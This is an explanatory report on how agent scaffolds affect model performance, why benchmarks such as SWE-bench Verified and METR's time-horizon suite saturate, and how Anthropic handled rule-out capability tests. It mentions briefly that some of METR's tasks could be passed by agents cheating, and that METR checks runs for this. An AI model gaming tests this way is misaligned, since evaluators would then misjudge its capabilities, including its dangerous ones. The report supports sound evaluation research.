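The tools matter less partly because developers now train models for this kind of work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, describes how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check results and recover from errors. Scaffolds used to handle much of this. But even mini-SWE-agent has to run the model's commands and return the results, and its users still need somewhere safe to run them.

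### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The mini-SWE-agent scores come from SWE-bench Verified, which has since lost much of its value as a test. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded, and it became a standard way to compare coding models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

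OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because the tests required a particular implementation. In one case, they required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

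OpenAI had picked problems that a model found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed only those problems would score about 84%, not far above the record at the time.

Some models could pass faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs of memorization. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only the problem's identification code.

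OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. In eight months, the best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

Memorised answers may also have made mini-SWE-agent look better than it would on unfamiliar code. A model that has memorised which file contained a bug has less need for search tools, and one that has memorised the fix hardly needs to investigate at all. Memorisation may therefore have reduced the advantage that the more elaborate scaffolds had with Sonnet 4, though it can't explain why they scored higher.

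Other testers still use some special tools. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it labels "Flawed", in a simple loop but gives models two file-editing tools as well as the shell. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that these tools have lasted through several generations of coding models with only minor changes. Epoch's scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it improved its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could process. Because it made these changes together, the rise does not show how much the scaffold contributed.

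Mini-SWE-agent has become a common way to compare models. SWE-bench's developers adopted it for a ranking in which every model gets the same minimal scaffold, so that differences in score reflect the models. A newer benchmark, DeepSWE, does the same with problems its makers wrote from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. All of DeepSWE's current results come from mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI, so they don't measure how much a more elaborate scaffold would add.

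## Does scaffolding stop mattering as models improve?

Anthropic's engineers and the SWE-agent team removed much of their scaffolds as models improved, so the model and the scaffold changed together. In 2026, researchers published several controlled comparisons that changed only the scaffold, and they mostly found that elaborate procedures add little to a strong model's success rate. Giving the model tools still matters a great deal, and the choice of scaffold can multiply the cost.

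### Machine-learning competitions

The most detailed comparison is *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. It tested agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each competition, the agent uses the data provided to train a machine-learning model that makes accurate predictions, such as identifying a whale from a photograph. The agent wins a medal if it does well enough against the original human entrants. Other researchers had built elaborate scaffolds for these competitions, with search procedures and teams of specialised agents.

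Brilliantov and colleagues built a scaffold in steps and measured the effect of each step. They ran all versions on the same hardware and compared versions with the same model and the same amount of time. Most of the experiments used GLM 5.2, a strong model that anyone can download.

In the simplest version, the model could only write text. It got a description of the competition and a summary of the data, and replied with a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and sent back any error message. In the next version, the model worked in a folder containing the data, where it could open files, run commands and test its code as it went. Both versions had six hours to produce one entry. This working environment had the largest effect of anything in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another strong model, improved dramatically, and even the much weaker Gemma 4 31B did better.

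The researchers then gave the agent 24 hours and split the work into shorter sessions, each producing an entry. They tried four rules for where a session should start: from the latest entry, from the best so far, from one chosen by a formula that balances good entries against little-explored ones, or from scratch. No rule did significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points on the competitions' leaderboards, which could easily be chance.

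Next, they removed the search rules. The agent got a single 24-hour session and decided what to try, and the scaffold only prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. This agent, called Malena, won medals in 59.4% of 29 competitions. Its medal rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than under the four search rules, and all four differences were statistically significant. So one change beyond the working environment did help, but it removed structure.

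Finally, they added more agents. They tested this on 14 competitions, leaving out those that Gemma could already solve and those that Kimi K3 could not.

| Version, with GLM 5.2 | Medal rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 48–63% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to helpers | 45.2% | 38–55% |
| Three agents working independently | 52.4% | 43–62% |
| Three agents that can message each other | 33.3% | 24–41% |

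The agents that could message each other did significantly worse than the single agent. The other differences could be due to chance. Three agents shared one machine, and they were bad at choosing which entry to submit. If the messaging agents had always submitted their best work, they would have won medals 53.0% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the single agent. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that separate sessions test their entries in different ways, which makes the scores hard to compare.

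They also ran four scaffolds that other researchers had published. MLEvolve, for example, keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly asks the model to improve, repair or combine them. The table gives medal rates over 30 competitions, and a dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
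| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, the plain agent beat all four by a wide margin. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals but placed higher on the leaderboards on average. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash could be due to chance. The exception is Gemma, the weakest of the models, with which MLEvolve beat 43% of human entries on average and the plain agent beat 32%. That difference was significant, although the difference in medals was not. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that weaker models still benefit when people design the workflow for them.

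The strong models seem to have needed less help because they were already doing the kind of search that the MLEvolve scaffold is programmed to do. The logs show that when left alone, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 built one general program and then spent the rest of the run trying out changes to it, reusing their earlier work.

Malena did have a few extra tools. One reported the time left and how busy the hardware was, and another ran jobs in the background. Removing the background tool made no significant difference, but removing both cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, apparently because the agent lost track of time. The medal rate also fell, to 48.9%, when the scaffold sent unrequested reminders of the time at four fixed points in the run.

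### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who counted how often coding agents get new releases, also tested whether the new releases are better. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same model on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate did not improve significantly, and some early releases solved more problems than later ones. The later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls and tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and customers pay for.

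Users often notice that an agent has got worse after an update and usually blame the model. In this experiment the model never changed, so any real decline had to come from the scaffold. The project's automatic checks missed every decline that the researchers traced to a specific change, because the checks test whether the software runs properly, not how well the agent works.

Some of the development may have been useful. Releases with more new features tended to solve more problems (correlation 0.44), though they also used more tokens. Releases made up mostly of fixes used more tokens without solving more problems.

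These results do not show that Qwen Code's scaffold is useless. Every release let the model run commands and edit files, so the experiment never tested the model without a working scaffold. The experiment was also small. If a new release solved every problem the old one did plus five more of the 50, its score would rise by 10 points. Yet with one run of each, a standard statistical test would put the probability of such a one-sided result at 6% if the releases were equally good, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. Having 35 releases makes a steady improvement easier to detect, but the researchers could still have missed a modest one.

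### Where scaffolds still make a difference

With an older model, much could depend on the scaffold. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best agent solved 147 problems, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. All five solved the same 52 problems, and 184 were solved by at least one agent. GPT-4o could therefore solve 37 problems in other scaffolds that it did not solve in the best one.

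Chance explains some of those 37. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, even in a single scaffold. Hao and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 37 depended on the scaffold. But the gap of 45 problems between the best and worst agents is too large to be mostly luck.

There is also evidence from a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a general agent on OpenAI's Codex and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how much of a game the agent completes and how few moves it needs compared with people. The basic instructions told the agent to continue until it had finished. The stop-and-report version told it to stop and report back if it met a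 problem or was unsure what to do. Nobody read the reports, and a script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue.

| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report with scripted restarts | Scaffold designed for the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
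| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Stop-and-report raised the average score in every row. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes that Rodionov had not used to develop it. It made little difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, where three averages rose slightly and one fell.

In the version with scripted restarts, a script decided when to restart instead of the agent, and scores rose by another 2 to 11 points. The script followed instructions that were already in the agent's description of the games, which were to restart after losing and otherwise avoid restarting. The scaffold in the last column also sorted the agent's observations by level and attempt, and required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked. It gave the agent no extra information about the rules. The general agent could have organised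 its work in the same way but was not required to, and it did worse.

By one measure, the specialised scaffold became more useful as models improved. It recovered about a third of the points that the general agent missed in the top row, and about four fifths in the bottom row. Its lead over the general agent fell from 26 points to 8, which could suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve, but a score close to 100% leaves little room for a lead.

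The higher-scoring versions also used more computation. The specialised scaffold cost nearly seven times as much as the general agent in the top row and 1.7 times as much in the bottom row. Rodionov did not test the general agent with the same budget, so part of the benefit may come simply from longer reasoning. The averages also come from only two or three runs of each version.

Scaffolds can help a weak model much more than a strong one, especially when a strong model writes them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small, cheap model. The tasks were four sets of questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The strong model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%. Gemini 3.5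 Flash, which was better at the questions to begin with, gained less.

Most of the improvement came from taking work away from the small model. The scaffolds sorted questions by type, used ordinary code to keep track of who had seen what, and forced answers into the right format. On one of the four sets, they used rules that gave the answers almost mechanically. Such rules would probably fail on questions from another source, so the jump to 91% does not mean that GPT-5.4-mini became that much better at understanding people. The method could still suit a company that wants to handle thousands of similar requests with a cheap model.

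Scaffolds differ most in how many tokens they use to solve a task. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. OpenCode's runs, for example, tended to sit idle until they ran out of time.

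The simplest scaffold can cost more to run than a more complex one. In the machine-learning competitions, the plain agent with GLM 5.2 used about $12 of tokens per run, while AiScientist used about $2. The plain agent sent its whole growing conversation to the model again at every step, whereas AiScientist regularly started new, shorter ones. Renting the hardware cost another $24 to $85 per run, so the total bills were proportionally much closer.

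### Which benefits shrink and which last

Two cases from Hao and colleagues help reconcile these results. In the first, agents building statistical models often measured accuracy on their training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. The language model could set aside separate data for testing, but it didn't do so reliably until the scaffold included an instruction to. In the second, agents fixing bugs saved their changes with `git commit`, as programmers normally do. The test collected only uncommitted changes, so these agents submitted nothing. An instruction to check before submitting raised the success rate by more than two points.

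A better model may well set aside test data without a reminder. Developers can train good habits like this into a model and then delete the reminder. The same goes for planning, searching among possible solutions and checking its work, which is most of what the elaborate competition scaffolds did. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 had evidently learned enough of these skills, but Gemma had not.

However capable a model is, it can't know how a particular test collects its answers unless the scaffold supplies that information or lets the model find it. Much the same is true of the time left in a run, which may be why Malena did worse without the tool that reported it. A stronger model may also use information better. In Rodionov's maze experiment, seven practice mazes before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both reasoning settings, but the same practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at the extra-high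 setting.

Access to files and commands will also stay necessary, because even the most capable model needs software to run its code.

Differences in cost may shrink without disappearing. With the weakest set-up in Rodionov's games, the specialised scaffold cost nearly seven times as much as the general agent, but with the strongest it cost only 1.7 times as much. A scaffold still determines how much text the model receives at each step and when a failing attempt ends, so a more capable model can still be expensive to run in a wasteful scaffold.

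Scripted restarts are harder to classify. The agent had the rule and could follow it, but a script still did better. The script's benefit fell from 11 points with the weakest set-up to 2 with the strongest, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably better at following the rule, though its scores also had less room to rise.

### What distorts the comparisons

Developers need a scaffold to train a model to work as an agent. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse with another, even a well-designed one. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that developers reportedly train some models, including Claude, for use with particular scaffolds. A comparison of two scaffolds may partly measure which one is more like the scaffold used in training.

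Training may partly explain the finding that a plain scaffold is enough. Most coding agents let the model read files, edit them and run commands, so models probably get a lot of practice with those tools. They may get little or none with MLEvolve's tree of programs. Brilliantov and colleagues found signs that training matters. The final versions of the DeepSeek V4 models gained more from a working environment than the preview versions did, and Gemma gained from it despite being small. They infer that skill with tools matters more here than model size.

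Software faults and poor settings can also be mistaken for differences in quality. When the EPFL and Apple researchers first connected MLEvolve to GLM 5.2, every request for an answer in a fixed format failed, and they had to repair the connection before they could start. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting, MLEvolve won no medals in ten competitions. At the medium setting it won medals in 25% of runs, because shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many programs in the same 24 hours. The researchers used the medium setting, but a team that hadn't checked would have reported that the scaffold was useless with that model.

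In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe many problems with scaffolds that they ran into during 21,730 test runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Scaffolds often contained code written for specific models. When OpenAI removed one option from the interface to its o3 and o4-mini models, several scaffolds stopped working. They also had to discard their results for a customer-service scaffold that had leaked test data to the agent. Before this project, researchers had tested four or more of the nine models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

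Even careful experiments are often too small to rule out a useful gain. Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between three independent agents and one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 points better to 15 points worse. Their results are good evidence that extra agents don't bring a large benefit on these competitions, but they are still compatible with an 8-point improvement, which a company might pay for.

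### Will models absorb their scaffolds?

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that making a scaffold more elaborate brings little improvement for the effort when the model already works well by itself. They connect this to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. On this view, models gradually learn in training to do what engineers once built scaffolds to do, until little of the scaffold is left except the tools and a place to run them.

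Others expect useful scaffolding to move to harder tasks. Once models can do today's work unaided, people will give them longer, harder jobs, and the models will need help again. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder fits this pattern, since with Opus 4.6 it was worth its cost only on harder tasks.

A scaffold has to supply something the model lacks, though, and a hard task alone doesn't make it useful. Brilliantov and colleagues sorted their 30 competitions into four groups by difficulty. The plain agent's lead over the published scaffolds was largest in the second-hardest group, and it kept a small lead in the hardest one. If difficulty were enough, the elaborate scaffolds should have caught up there. These strong models apparently lacked little that the published scaffolds could give them. The result for Gemma fits either explanation, since the competitions were harder for Gemma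 and it had also learned less.

How much of a scaffold's work models absorb may depend on training costs. A model can practise fixing small bugs many times, because each attempt is quick and a test shows whether it worked. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that training models specifically for machine-learning competitions is expensive, because each attempt can take 24 hours. Scaffolds for jobs that last days or weeks could therefore stay useful longer than those for bug fixing.

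To settle the question, researchers would need to follow several generations of models on tasks that get harder as the models improve, and compare each model with and without a scaffold at equal cost. Rodionov's experiment comes closest, but it covers two models and a fixed set of games, at unequal cost.

Models may also take over the design of scaffolds, which would leave people with less of the engineering even if scaffolds remain. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the logs of GPT-5-mini's attempts at about 20 practice tasks in each area and then write it a better scaffold. GPT-5-mini then averaged 66% across 13 sets of new tasks, compared with 60% for the best human-designed method. Opus 4.5 also scored higher when it did the tasks itself with a scaffold it had written. When GPT-5-mini wrote the scaffolds, they failed to beat the human designs in most areas. The human designs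 were general prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step, so the experiment does not show that Opus 4.5 can match a scaffold that specialists have built for one kind of work.

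## Why do capability tests stop giving answers?

A test can only compare models that pass part of it and fail part of it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and that models improve so fast that they spend very little time in the useful middle range. Researchers call this saturation. It makes choosing between products harder, but it is a bigger problem for safety, because developers rely on tests to show that a model cannot yet do something dangerous, and they lose that evidence once the model passes.

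METR's time horizon has the same problem, even though a length of time has no maximum score. METR can only measure it with the tasks it has, and by early 2026 it had few tasks that the best models could not do.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the method. METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the geometric mean is six. These people are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone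 who already knew the code would probably be faster.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. METR fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. Because the curve uses the logarithm of the task length, going from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen.

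METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that β averaged roughly 0.6 in the original suite. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a time horizon of one hour would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes.

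These are averages over many tasks, but an agent often succeeds every time or fails every time at a given task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Outside researchers have checked two of the method's assumptions. One is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both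 are tenfold increases. This changes the interpretation of past progress more than current measurements, because the best models are now far beyond 30 minutes.

METR also treats the human times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time (how long the best time horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder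 tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

### Why a near-perfect score is so vague

As a simplified example of a model passing almost everything, suppose a suite has 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and β is 0.6. The table gives the time horizon for different numbers of passes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the model's true pass rate, converted into hours.

| Tasks passed, out of 20 | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
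|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 5 to 50 hours |
| 15 | 57 hours | 17 to 240 hours |
| 18 | 200 hours | 39 to 2,500 hours |
| 19 | 480 hours | 57 to 36,000 hours |
| 20 | no finite estimate | at least 100 hours |

When an agent passes about half the tasks in a 20-task test, one more success changes the estimate of its time horizon only a little. Passing 11 tasks instead of 10 raises the estimate from 16 hours to 20. The nineteenth success more than doubles the estimate, and the twentieth removes any upper limit. An agent that fails one task in 20 might fail one in four in the long run, or one in 800, and 20 tasks are too few to tell which.

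Even the lower limits hold only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond 16 hours, and this suite has no tasks longer than that to check it.

METR's real calculation is less extreme, because its suite has tasks of many lengths and METR estimates β from the results. To get confidence intervals, METR repeatedly resamples its tasks and runs at random and refits the curve to each sample. But when a model fails only a handful of tasks, some samples contain hardly any of those tasks and produce enormous time horizons.

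### How Opus 4.6 outgrew the new tasks

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number of these long tasks to 31. The updates and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

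The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate of 4.8 hours under the old suite to 2.3 times the estimate of 5.3 hours under the new one.

New tasks also changed the estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, progress looked faster, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall. Anyone comparing a 2025 estimate with a 2026 one still needs to check which suite produced each.

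Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. That made the interval proportionally wider than the one for Opus 4.5 before METR had added any tasks. The interval was wide enough that Opus 4.6 could be no better than Opus 4.5 or could handle tasks 12 times as long.

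With so few failures, small choices in the analysis matter a lot. The newsletter Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI* gave what were apparently the first published figures for Opus 4.6, a time horizon of 14.5 hours with an upper bound of 98. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Two days later, Cotra was using a time horizon of 12 hours with an upper bound of 66. The correction was well within the confidence interval, but it lowered the upper bound by 32 hours.

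METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model. On the same day it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite", which was less than four months old. METR could still say that a model was at least very good at this kind of work, but it could no longer set an upper limit on the model's ability with much confidence, and safety decisions usually depend on that limit.

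### The November 2026 update

METR anticipated this problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build much longer ones. It published the result on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

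The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

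The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so it gives no sign of a slowdown. In March 2025, METR's figure was about seven months for the whole period since 2019, although some news reports say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months.

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

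Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on test-design tasks, when a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". That is a considerable improvement, though METR's researchers evidently would not yet use the results. If models become good at designing tests, they could help replace the tests they outgrow.

Part of the gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check success, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might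 not have sped up as much.

Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall capabilities index. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

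A time horizon of one working week does not mean that a company can hand over a week of any employee's work. METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. In earlier work, METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

Tasks that require judgment could stay useful for longer because models still fail many of them, but they are slower to grade and graders may disagree. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

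### What it costs to replace a test

Most of the expense of a long task comes from measuring how long it takes people. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one. That would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of expert work, or 80 working weeks. At $300 an hour, it would cost $960,000, not including the cost of inventing the tasks or writing the software that scores them.

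The real number of hours would probably be higher. METR averages only the successful attempts, so failed attempts take up hours without adding data. If one attempt in five failed after the full 32 hours, METR would need 125 attempts to get 100 successes, and the total would rise to 4,000 hours. Estimates are much quicker to produce, which helps explain why METR used them for 26 of its 31 long tasks, but they add uncertainty to the tasks that determine the best models' results.

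Paying more experts can shorten the work only up to a point. Ten experts could finish 3,200 hours in eight weeks, but people have to design, test and correct the tasks first, and models improve in the meantime.

If β is again 0.6, the logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how fast models would catch up with a set of 32-hour tasks. In February 2026, Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour time horizon, would have passed about 30% of them, which is a good level of difficulty for a new test. By November, a model with a 40-hour time horizon would have passed 55%. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will pass 69% by March 2027 and 80% by the end of June. A team that took a year to build the set would get only a few months of good use from it before the upper limits became vague again.

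A more basic problem is that task length may become a less useful measure as tasks get longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR counts only work that is hard to split into independent pieces. Cotra points out that such work becomes rarer as projects get longer. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts, and hardly anyone does a year-long project alone. If agents can divide projects in the same way, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and a longer time horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring a task by the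 calendar time a large team would need.

### Anthropic's rule-out tests

Developers face the same difficulty with tests of dangerous abilities. A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No short test can reproduce that job. Anthropic could instead give a model tasks that such a researcher should be able to do and, if the model failed, conclude that it could not yet replace the researcher.

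A model that fails the tasks is probably below the capability threshold, but a model that passes may be above it or may only be good at well-defined tasks. Anthropic had been able to rule out the ability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of these tests, so they could no longer show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

In one of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a computer chip, without changing the program's results. The speed-up more than doubled when Anthropic tried the same model, Opus 4.6, in a different scaffold.

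The choice of scaffold matters a great deal for a test meant to rule out a capability. Suppose a developer treats a 100-fold speed-up as a warning sign, and its usual scaffold produces a 60-fold one. The developer would conclude that the model is below the threshold, but a better scaffold might have produced a 130-fold speed-up. Failure may only mean that nobody has found the right scaffold yet, although success in any scaffold proves that a model can do something.

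Evaluators call the search for that set-up "elicitation". METR does this on a separate, smaller group of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold for each new model and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget and whether it passed any tasks by cheating.

The scaffold does not always make such a difference. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models in both on the original tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 in Inspect. On the new suite, METR ran three models in both systems and got nearly the same results. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the next model will be as sensitive as Opus 4.6 was on the kernel task, so it has to try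 several scaffolds, which lengthens a process that already takes weeks.

### What Anthropic used instead

Anthropic's tests had reached their limit, so it asked 16 of its own researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague. They said no, and Anthropic treated the model as below the threshold.

The survey had some advantages over the tests. The respondents knew the job and had worked with the model, and they could consider things a short task leaves out, such as whether the model notices that a project is going wrong. Later results on judgment tasks also make their answer plausible, since in November much stronger models still struggled to design a useful test.

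But an opinion survey is weak evidence for such a decision. All 16 researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. They may also have had the same blind spots. If none of the 16 had tried a scaffold like the one that doubled the kernel result, asking more colleagues would not have helped. A survey also has no fixed scale, so a later "no" from different people about a stronger model would be hard to compare with this one.

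Other methods have drawbacks too. Researchers can measure how much a model speeds up people's work, but such studies can take months, and by then the developer may have released another model. They can also give models problems that nobody has solved, which avoids the need to measure how long people take. But once someone publishes a solution, the problem is no longer a reliable test, because later models may have seen the solution in training.

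METR has tried to set upper limits by extrapolating from the trend. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, on an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR asked whether another six months of development could lead to dangerous levels of automated AI research, assuming that progress did not suddenly speed up. Unlike a test of a finished model, this approach can look ahead, but its conclusions depend on the assumption about the trend being right.

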